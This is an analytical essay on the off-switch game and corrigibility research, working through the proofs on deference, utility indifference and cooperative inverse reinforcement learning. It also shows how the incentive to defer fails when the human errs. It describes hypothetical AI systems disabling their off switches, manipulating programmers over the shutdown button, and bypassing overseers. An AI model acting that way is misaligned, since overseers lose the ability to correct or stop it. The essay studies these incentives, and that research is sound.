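# The off-switch game as evidence: how far a theorem in a toy model should raise confidence in an alignment idea

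## The shutdown problem and the question this case raises

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an AI system that stops when people tell it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke that order, and otherwise does useful work. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives one well-known answer. It models the problem as a game with a handful of moves and proves that, under certain conditions, a robot unsure of what a human wants does better by letting her switch it off than by acting without her. Supporters took the proof as a reason to build AI systems that are uncertain about their own objectives, and critics have questioned that inference for a decade. Alignment researchers often offer a theorem about a small model as grounds for confidence in a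 large idea, so the case is useful beyond the shutdown problem.

### Why a robot with a fixed goal may resist

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its standard form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described tendencies, including self-protection, that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His usual example, as in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so if it ranks actions by the chess that follows from them, it will rank allowing shutdown very low. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the point to friends, while adults at his lectures had angrily denied it. He grants exceptions for perverse goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

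Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley authors, used coffee instead of chess as his example. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he argued that a robot whose only directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. His 2017 slides include the slogan version, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the robot values a delivered cup of coffee at 10 and everything else at 0, and expects a one-in-five chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 8. Disabling the switch first is worth 10 minus whatever the robot loses by doing so, so the robot disables it whenever that loss is below 2. The robot does this even though it places no value on survival itself. The person's reason for reaching for the switch doesn't matter either. She may have seen that the coffee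 is about to spill over a laptop, but the robot's goal is fixed, so it doesn't treat her alarm as evidence about the cup's value.

A shutdown button works for simple machines. But Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, pointed out that a sufficiently capable system might consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building new agents that have no button. Explaining to the system that it was given the wrong goal does not help either, because an agent that maximises one utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) still scores a change to the intended one as a loss. They thought penalising deception was no better, because it gives the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of "deception" misses. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding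 a refrigerating element.

### Corrigibility and the indifferent agent

Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wrote *Corrigibility* with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent accepts attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

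That is a lot to formalise, so they shrank it to a button and three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is their first and untrusted attempt at writing down their goals, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They must combine these into a single function U that meets five conditions:

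1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination rewards the agent according to U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's incentives then depend on the size of the shutdown reward, c. For example, if normal work is worth 10 and an honest agent faces a 30% chance of shutdown, honesty is worth 7 + 0.3c. By sacrificing 1 from its normal work, the agent can deceive the programmers and cut the chance to 10%, which is worth 8.1 + 0.1c and beats honesty whenever c is below 5.5. It can instead sacrifice the same amount to alarm them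 and raise the chance to 50%, which is worth 4.5 + 0.5c and beats honesty whenever c is above 12.5. Between those values honesty is the best choice, but only because manipulation takes so much away from normal work. If the sacrifice is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to 9.55–10.25, and if there is no sacrifice, c must be exactly 10 for the agent to have no reason to manipulate people. Soares and colleagues proved both the low-reward and high-reward results in general form.

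So the shutdown reward has to match what the agent expects from carrying on, and keep matching it as those expectations change. Armstrong already had a device for this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would simply seize the detonator first. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to bother, and would most likely defect, if it ever did, by a simpler plan that left the detonator in the guard's hands. He proposed adding a correction to the AI's utility on one branch of a chance event so that both branches have equal expected value. For the button, Soares and colleagues wrote the idea as

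U = U_N if nobody presses, and U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where a₁ is the agent's first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

If the button is pressed, the term f adds to the agent's utility the amount it would have expected from carrying on, minus the amount it expects from shutting down. With f included in U, the expected utility of any first action a₁ is E[U_N | no press; a₁], whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press. When the button is pressed, the agent shuts down.

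The same equation produces two failures. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little effort, which slightly lowers U_N, and f cancels whatever U_S would have deducted for machines that keep running. The agent therefore skips the work, no matter how little effort it takes or how much harm results. For the second failure, suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. An agent that builds a small arm to press its shutdown button on tails expects 10, because "no press" now implies heads. It behaves as though pressing the button after tails had prevented tails. Soares and colleagues thought the coin case might be repaired by replacing this conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened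 if nobody had pressed the button. They found the machinery case harder, because compensating for lost shutdown value is close to the core of the method. They left the problem open.

The Berkeley group thought indifference too weak for much the same reason. An indifferent robot does not fight over its switch, but it also makes no effort to keep the switch working. In their slides, *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues noted that indifference leaves no way to create an incentive to preserve the ability to shut down. They also traced the difficulty back to the design of the reward function. A designer builds an off switch because she does not yet know whether she will want to use it, but any fixed reward function commits her at design time to a robot that prefers the switch on, which they called dangerous, or one that prefers it off, which they called useless.

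"The Off-Switch Game" proposes leaving the robot uncertain about the reward. Soares and colleagues had considered this idea in 2015, before the theorem was published, and doubted it. In their example, which they called overly simplistic, an agent is told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and has to learn what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would be uncertain only about how to satisfy them and not about the goal itself, which was wrong.

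### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a robot and a human share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff is. The robot therefore has no separate interest to protect, and it can learn about the payoff by watching what the human does. Lecture slides by Russell use the term and list deferring to the human and asking permission among the game's optimal solutions.

The idea has an ancestor in Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a journal article of 2014 that grew out of a conference paper of 2007. They modelled an assistant that observes someone's actions, cannot see her goal, and chooses helpful steps; their examples run from sorting email to helping people with dementia. In their model the person is part of the environment, with habits that the assistant predicts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative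 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made her a player, who can choose her actions partly for what they will teach the robot. Inverse reinforcement learning, in their title, means inferring someone's reward function from her behaviour, and "cooperative" marks the change. (They also took care that a robot which sees a human reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring coffee, and should not come to want coffee.)

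Formally, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, consists of

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and one for the robot, A_R;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the true parameter θ;
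- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, known to both players;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for later rewards.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe what the other did. A pair of strategies is best if it maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one best pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

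One of their examples shows what the extra player adds. A human wants paperclips and staples in a proportion θ that the robot does not know. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot's prior is uniform. If she acts as though the robot were absent, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, guesses 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that θ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared payoff gives her enough reason to teach the robot without being told to.

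The off-switch game is an assistance game in which each player makes only one decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human by proposing its action and letting her approve it or switch the robot off. The theorem is that deferring to a rational human is never worse than either alternative.

The main events run as follows:

- **2015:** Soares and colleagues define corrigibility and leave the shutdown problem unsolved.
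- **June 2016:** Russell, in Scientific American, proposes machines that start out uncertain about human values.
- **2016:** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the CIRL game.
- **2017:** the same four authors publish the deference theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*.
- **2019:** Russell (2019) presents the theorem on a lecture slide as an answer to the coffee robot.
- **2021:** Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue at length about which ideas in alignment are deep.
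- **2024:** *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) reverses the usual approach with an AI whose goal is its own shutdown.
- **2025–26:** researchers put forward further formal proposals for safe and correctable agents.

### Toy models and deep ideas

A toy model is a small, idealised model built to isolate one mechanism. Soares and colleagues used the phrase for their own work and wrote that the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would quite likely look nothing like their two utility functions. *The Off-Switch Game* makes a stronger claim for its model. It compares the model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract version of many messier situations with more people, more machines, deception and coercion, and expresses the belief that its core insights will generalise.

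The two papers also used their toys in opposite directions, which matters for what each can support. Soares and colleagues mostly reported failures. If a method cannot handle one button and a coin, its defenders have to explain why a richer world would be kinder to it. A success in a toy carries less, because the modeller may have left out the very thing that makes the problem hard. (Failures can be artefacts too, as the coin case perhaps is, so this is a difference of degree.)

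A success would be stronger evidence if the idea behind it were deep. Here, an idea is deep if it captures what makes the problem hard, so that its conclusions survive changes of detail and it yields results that nobody built into it. Alignment researchers often call ideas deep but seldom define the word. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations by discussing "deep" and "shallow" patterns of problem-solving. Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, gave the example that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that, because the two tasks share nearly everything. He thought that proving theorems and manipulating people have more in common than it seems, and that someone who hasn't grasped the shared structure will keep underestimating how far skills transfer.

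In their second conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory, on which Yudkowsky based much of his pessimism. Ngo said that deep theories "tend to shed light in all sorts of unexpected places", and that people easily overrate a theory that elegantly fits what they already know. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions look unimpressive because it is already common sense that people want some things more than others and act accordingly. He cited the Apollo programme as evidence, since creatures that evolution had shaped for the savanna also went to the moon. Ngo agreed that fitting old data counts for something, but still thought that such a fundamental theory should have predicted something new.

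Ngo also worried that even powerful abstractions become "messier" when they meet the real world. His example was recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves its own design. Yudkowsky's early writing had relied on this idea, but deep learning then produced powerful systems in a different way. Yudkowsky answered that messiness "tells you very little of itself" unless one can say which way it pushes. Ngo thought it pushes toward the abstraction not applying at all. Yudkowsky preferred to describe his old error as a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. Ngo replied that such an argument usually has an unstated premise, that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction irrelevant, and that the argument is incorrect once this premise is included. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

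Neither man was discussing the off-switch game, but the exchange fits it closely. A correct theorem holds in its own model, so any error must lie in the unstated premise that real robots and overseers resemble the model in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky's demand for a direction is also the more useful part of the dispute for anyone judging a proof, because they can meet it by changing one assumption at a time, such as how the human behaves or how many rounds there are, and checking whether the robot still defers.

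A reader in 2017 might already have known the coffee argument, the 2015 warning about agents whose uncertainty is defined by a mistaken formula, and the fact that an agent indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to protect its off switch. She would also have known from common sense that a helper who is unsure what someone wants should ask. If she then checked the Berkeley proof and found no mistake, what should she have believed that she did not believe before?

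## State exactly what was proved

She cannot answer that until she knows the theorem's exact conditions, and a summary such as "an uncertain robot lets people switch it off" omits most of them. The first check on a formal proposal is therefore to write out its theorem in full. This is quick for the off-switch game, because the rules fit in a small table and the proof takes a few lines.

### The rules and the payoffs

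The robot moves first, and it can act at once, switch itself off or defer to the human. Acting at once means taking some action, a, without asking. This option represents any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the off switch and then taking the action.

Let U now stand for what a is worth to the human. A switched-off robot is worth 0 to her, which only fixes the zero point of the scale, so U is positive if a is better for her than nothing and negative if it is worse. Robot and human receive the same payoff:

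| Robot's move | She would let it go ahead | She would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Her decision affects the outcome only in the last row. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the values U might take. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) restated the rules as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature draws the payoff.

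The robot also needs some expectation of how she will behave. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)·U] on average, since everything she stops becomes 0, and the deference incentive is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity can be written as

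Δ = min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)·U] }.

The first entry is how much better deferring is than acting at once, and the second is how much better it is than switching off. Deferring is a best choice exactly when neither entry is negative.

These definitions leave open where the robot's uncertainty comes from. Suppose one robot booking a hotel room knows the hotel well but not the human's tastes, while another knows her tastes perfectly but doesn't know, as she does, about the building work next door. Both have a spread of possible values for U, and the formula treats them alike. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* gives a similar case, in which a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some key fact and choose a course that she knows to be disastrous. The mathematics therefore covers uncertainty about the world as well as uncertainty about the objective, provided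 the human can tell whether the action is good. It gives no reason to think that uncertainty about the objective is especially good at making robots defer.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem concerns a rational human, meaning one who lets the action go ahead whenever U is 0 or more and switches the robot off whenever U is negative, so π(U) is always 1 or 0. She has to know what the action is worth to her, including its consequences, and never make a mistake when she answers. A careful person who is wrong about the hotel would not count as rational in this narrow sense.

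With the conditions written in, the theorem runs as follows. Suppose that

- the robot maximises the expected value of the human's payoff;
- it has only the three moves above, and deferring is free;
- the human is rational in the narrow sense;
- the robot predicts her behaviour correctly.

Then (1) Δ is never negative, so deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off. (2) If the robot assigns nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, Δ is positive, so deferring is better than both.

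To prove it, split the robot's expectation into two parts. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, counting all other cases as 0. Let L be the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad, written as a positive number. In symbols,

G = E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0) and L = E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0).

Acting at once brings the gains and the losses, so it is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a rational human keeps the gains and avoids the losses, so it is worth G. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, which gives

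Δ = min{G, L}.

Neither G nor L can be negative, which proves the first part. G is positive if the action might be good, and L is positive if it might be bad, which proves the second part.

The first part does not need probabilities. Whatever U turns out to be, deferring yields the larger of U and 0, and no other move can yield more. The robot loses nothing by deferring, even if its estimate of U is badly wrong.

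The second part depends on the robot's beliefs. If the robot is sure the action can't be bad, then L = 0, so Δ = 0 and deferring is only as good as acting at once. The theorem shows that deferring is never worse, but it doesn't determine which option the robot picks in a tie. A designer who wants the robot to defer in these cases has to add a rule for ties or some further incentive.

### The hotel booking

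In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for the human it works for. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the middle of the range. If the robot proposes the booking instead, she approves with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. She refuses with 40% probability, which is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The shortcut from the proof gives the same answer. Bad bookings have a 40% probability and an average loss of 20, so L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is smaller than G, at 18.

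Neth then makes the robot more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ has fallen to 0.5. The robot is 90% sure she would like the hotel and still does slightly better by asking, as the theorem requires.

| Range of possible payoffs | Act at once | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
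| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last row adds a third robot. All three ranges are 100 wide, so the robots are equally uncertain if uncertainty means the spread of possible payoffs. Their incentives to defer differ because their chances of making a bad booking differ. The third robot doesn't know where between 10 and 110 the hotel's value to her lies, but it knows the value is positive, so it gains nothing by asking. The theorem requires uncertainty about the sign of U, which is narrower than uncertainty about what the human wants.

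*The Off-Switch Game* contains plots of Δ for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Δ rises with the standard deviation and falls as the mean moves away from 0. If the mean is 10, for instance, standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40 give a Δ of about 0.8, 4.0 and 11.5. If the standard deviation stays at 20 and the mean rises from 10 to 20, Δ falls from 4.0 to 1.7. A normal distribution always leaves some probability on both sides of zero, so the incentive never vanishes completely, whereas it does vanish for the robot in the last row of the table.

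### Why the human's answer has value

The Berkeley group called their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that an agent never lowers its expected payoff by learning something before it chooses, if learning is free and the agent reasons ideally.

The result holds because, once the agent has heard an answer, the option that then looks best is at least as good, given that answer, as the option that looked best before. This is true for every possible answer, so it is also true on average. In the first hotel example, the robot chooses between 30 and 0 after an approval, and between −20 and 0 after a refusal. Taking the better option each time is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for choosing before hearing the answer.

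Good's theorem has conditions of its own, which Neth sets out. The agent maximises expected utility, and it is certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation. "Free" learning changes neither the available options nor what they are worth. (The last condition could fail if the robot's proposal changed what the human wanted.)

Good's agent hears the answer and then decides for itself, whereas the robot in the off-switch game has handed the decision to the human. This difference doesn't matter if the human is rational. She refuses only when U is negative, so a robot that was free to ignore her would still switch off. Neth notes that the difference makes the analogy imperfect, because learning from someone and deferring to her can lead to different actions once the robot may misread what she wants.

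So the inequality was fifty years old when the theorem came out, and Neth lists similar results going back to Janina Hosiasson's in 1931. The new step was to treat the off switch as a source of information about the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* explains why researchers might have missed it. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, an agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward and use the average. A robot that thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 would then behave like one that is certain the hotel is worth 10. But this shortcut assumes that the agent can't learn more about its reward, and in the off-switch game the robot can learn more from whether the human switches it off.

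The link to information also explains why her choice must depend on U. If she still approves 60% of the robot's proposals but decides by lottery, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once. Deferring to the rational human, who also approves 60% of the time, is worth 18. The difference of 12 comes entirely from which bookings are approved. In general, deferring to someone who approves with a fixed probability p is worth p·E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The Berkeley group compared such a human to lightning, which can also stop a robot but gives it no information about whether the action was good. They likened the result to the indifference obtained by Soares and colleagues, since the robot at best has no preference between deferring and one of its other moves.

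"The Off-Switch Game" describes the mistake as treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment, but its proof requires only that her answer track U. An automatic checker that stopped the robot exactly when U was negative would give it the same incentive to defer as a rational human would, even with no human present. The robot values accurate information about U, and a person holding the switch is one possible source.

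### A robot that is certain

By Corollary 1, if the robot is certain about U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

The formula for Δ gives this directly. If the robot is certain that U has a particular value u, the expectations drop out, and

Δ = min{ −u·(1 − π(u)), u·π(u) }.

If u is positive, the first entry is 0 or less and the second is 0 or more, so the minimum is the first. If u is negative, the minimum is the second. Hence

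- Δ = −u·(1 − π(u)) when u is positive;
- Δ = u·π(u) when u is negative.

Both expressions are 0 if the human is sure to decide correctly and negative otherwise. A robot that is certain of an action's value is therefore indifferent to deferring if the human is rational, and prefers to decide alone if she might make a mistake. For example, if the robot is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and expects her to refuse it one time in ten, Δ is −1 and the robot books without asking.

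Equation 4 of *The Off-Switch Game* has these two cases the wrong way round, in both the preprint and the 2017 conference proceedings. It gives −U·(1 − π(U)) for negative U and U·π(U) for U of 0 or more. As printed, neither case could be negative, so a robot certain of U would be willing to defer to any human, however bad her judgement, which contradicts the corollary. This looks like a copying error. The corollary follows once the cases are swapped, and the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use the equation.

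The corollary is also worded a little loosely. The robot considers only one value of U possible, so the human only has to decide correctly at that value. Even if she misjudged every other hotel, the robot would still be indifferent about deferring to her on this one. Remark 1 combines the theorem and the corollary into a general lesson, that a cooperative robot's incentive to defer comes from uncertainty about the human's preferences together with the assumption that she chooses effectively. A second theorem covers the case where the robot is uncertain and the human sometimes errs.

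### What the uncertainty costs

*The Off-Switch Game* argues against making a robot as uncertain as possible to get it to defer. The Berkeley group imagined a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how payoffs vary among customers, and each customer can give the robot a noisy estimate of her own payoff. The designer could keep the robot very uncertain by making it believe that these estimates are noisier than they are.

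The group plotted the results for normally distributed payoffs. The robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. With more uncertainty than that, Δ kept rising but the value fell, and it fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

According to the group, the loss occurs because a completely uncertain robot cannot pick the right action to propose. Deferring itself does not cause the loss. In the basic game, with one possible action and a rational human, deferring always yields the larger of U and 0, so exaggerated uncertainty does not lower the payoff.

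A small example shows how this works. There are two hotels, one worth 30 to the human and the other worth −20, and the robot can propose only one of them. She has sent a garbled message that names the right hotel with probability 0.8. If the robot trusts the message, proposing the named hotel is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 and booking it outright is worth 20, so Δ is 4. If the designer has taught it to treat the message as pure noise, it picks a hotel at random. Proposing is then worth 15 and booking outright 5, so Δ is 10. The robot is now more eager to ask and less useful. With a second bad hotel on the list, a robot that ignores the message has only a one-in-three chance of proposing the good one:

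| | Value produced | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the message (two or three hotels) | 24 | 4 |
| Ignores it, two hotels | 15 | 10 |
| Ignores it, three hotels | 10 | 10 |

Raising Δ from 4 to 10 costs 9 units of value with two hotels and 14 with three.

The group concluded that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They also took the plots as evidence that systems which let people turn them off will probably produce less value, and that the incentive to allow this will be harder to create as decisions become more complex. These conclusions rest on plots for one family of distributions, and the group did not prove a general theorem about the trade-off. The trade-off is still awkward for the proposal, because even a robot that represents its uncertainty accurately becomes less uncertain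 as it learns, and the second hotel example shows how small the incentive can become while the robot's beliefs are still reasonable.

### The limits that the authors stated

The paper's conclusion calls the model a one-shot decision problem and leaves games with several rounds to future work. The robot therefore never has to consider what it will learn about the next proposal from the human's answer, or whether it will still need her afterwards.

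"The Off-Switch Game" also postpones the study of misspecification. It assumes "for now" that the robot's belief about U is the same distribution from which the game draws U, and the proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. Even if its belief about U is wrong, the robot can't do worse by deferring to a rational human. But if it wrongly rules out every bad outcome, it calculates that Δ is 0 and has no incentive to defer when the human most needs to stop it.

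"The Off-Switch Game" identifies as an important limitation that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. The paper says that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. In the first hotel example, if the robot could find out from the human's old reviews whether she would like the hotel, it could get the full 18 without leaving her able to switch it off.

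Earlier, "The Off-Switch Game" lists other complications that its model omits: a cost for disabling the switch, more options for the robot, a human who is unsure what the robot plans, and a second human. The paper leaves the effect of these changes open.

A differently worded version of *The Off-Switch Game* also describes a plan to study whether the robot has an incentive to manipulate the human, since she is its source of information about the objective. The group expected the close link to the value of information to prevent any incentive to mislead her about her own preferences. Theorem 1 can't settle this, because the robot in the game has no move that would change what she believes or wants.

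## Vary how well the human chooses and how the robot reasons

Theorem 1 requires a human who never answers wrongly and a robot that maximises expected value. The second check is to make each player more realistic and see whether the robot still defers. *The Off-Switch Game* begins this check with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler would struggle to understand a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. The Berkeley group thought it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch.

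### A fixed rate of error

In the simplest version, the human's answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the action is worth. G and L are again the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. She now approves only a share 1 − ε of the good actions, and she lets through a share ε of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

(1 − ε)G − εL.

Acting at once is still worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring therefore beats acting by L − ε(G + L) and beats switching off by G − ε(G + L), which gives

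Δ = min{G, L} − ε(G + L).

So deferring is a best choice only if

ε ≤ min{G, L} / (G + L).

This is a calculation from the model, not a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. G + L is the average size of the stakes, so each percentage point of error reduces the deference incentive by 1% of that average. The robot tolerates an error rate of at most one half, and it tolerates that much only if G and L are equal.

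The three hotel robots, whose beliefs differ but whose human is the same, come out very differently:

| Range of possible payoffs | G | L | Highest tolerated ε | Δ if ε is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% | 5.4 |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | −3.6 |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 0 | 0% | −6 |

Neth used Bayes' theorem to derive the same limit of about 1.2% for the second robot. He described the errors as misleading signals, which could arise because the robot mishears a yes as a no, or because the human lies about what she wants, deceives herself, or gives a false answer for strategic reasons.

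Suppose she errs one time in twenty. The first robot lets her decide and the second books the hotel without asking, so how reliable an overseer must be depends on what the robot believes. A designer could make her more reliable, for instance by asking her each question three times and taking the majority answer. If her mistakes were independent, this would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.7%, which is low enough for the second robot to defer. A more confident robot would still act without asking. Any robot with some doubt about the action will defer if the error rate is low enough, but no single rate above zero is low enough for every such robot.

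### Theorem 2

The Berkeley group studied a human whose mistakes depend on what is at stake. Their "noisily rational" human lets an action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows she approaches a coin toss. If β is 10, she wrongly refuses a hotel worth 5 to her about 38% of the time, but wrongly refuses one worth 50 less than 1% of the time.

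Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction).

A correction happens when the human overrides the robot's best guess. It is a refusal if μ is positive, since the robot would otherwise act, and an approval if μ is negative. The second term, |μ|·Pr(correction), would be the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random.

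The first term measures what her judgement adds. π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action gets better for her. The formula multiplies this by σ² because her responsiveness is worth more when the robot is more uncertain. For the noisily rational human, E[π′(U)] equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β, which is small if she is erratic or if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly.

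The proof uses a property of the normal distribution, that E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. Putting π in place of f gives the value of deferring, and subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives the theorem. (The printed proof sketch mixes up the cases of positive and negative μ in its wording, but the formula is right.)

Take a robot with μ = 10 and a human with β = 10:

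| σ | Value of her responsiveness | Loss from corrections | Δ | Δ if she were rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | −2.3 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The more certain robot is like the car with the toddler. It is fairly sure that its plan is good, so the human's refusals would mostly block a good plan. The less certain robot still defers to the same human, but its incentive to do so is about half what it would be if she were rational.

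If μ is 0, the second term of the formula disappears, and the robot defers to any human who is, on average, even slightly more likely to approve better actions. If E[π′(U)] is negative, meaning the human tends to approve worse actions more readily, the robot never defers, however uncertain it is.

Assuming that the human is noisily rational favors deference, because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Facing such a human with β = 5, the second hotel robot expects her to misjudge about 6% of its proposals, five times the limit in the earlier table. Yet Δ is about 0.18, so the robot defers. If she misjudged only 2% of proposals, but did so regardless of the stakes, Δ would be −0.32 and the robot would not defer. The plots in *The Off-Switch Game* do not cover an overseer with the opposite pattern of errors, who judges small errands well but large, unfamiliar plans badly.

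### Arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary mistakes

Wängberg and colleagues thought that normally distributed beliefs and this formula for human error were usually unrealistic, so they set out to avoid both. They also objected that game theory assumes rational players, which excludes a player who sometimes chooses badly. They therefore treated a mistaken human as a rational player with the wrong goal. With some probability she maximises her real utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative. Nature draws the value of the action, then draws which of the two goals she has.

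This turns the off-switch game into four small games, since the action may be good or bad and the human's goal may be the right one or the reverse. Her interests and the robot's coincide if her goal is the right one, but if it is the reverse, she loses whatever the robot gains. Wängberg and colleagues therefore described the game as non-cooperative, even though the robot is always trying to maximise her real payoff. In their view, the two come into conflict because they disagree about what would benefit her.

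Their main theorem reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that she answers correctly in each case. Let ε₊ be the rate at which she refuses good actions and ε₋ the rate at which she approves bad ones. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε₊)G − ε₋L, and the robot prefers acting to deferring exactly when

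ε₊G > (1 − ε₋)L.

If the two error rates are equal, this gives the same limit as before. (The published version contains two slips. The theorem has the probability of a correct answer where its own proof has the probability of a wrong one, and the condition for acting lacks a term, so that as printed it could never hold.)

Only wrong refusals give a robot that leans towards acting a reason to bypass the human. It loses nothing if she wrongly approves a bad action, because it would have taken that action anyway, so even a human who approves everything leaves it indifferent about asking her. But the second hotel robot will bypass a human who wrongly refuses 2% of good hotels, even if she catches every bad one. This is awkward for a safety proposal, because a cautious overseer will tend to refuse some good actions.

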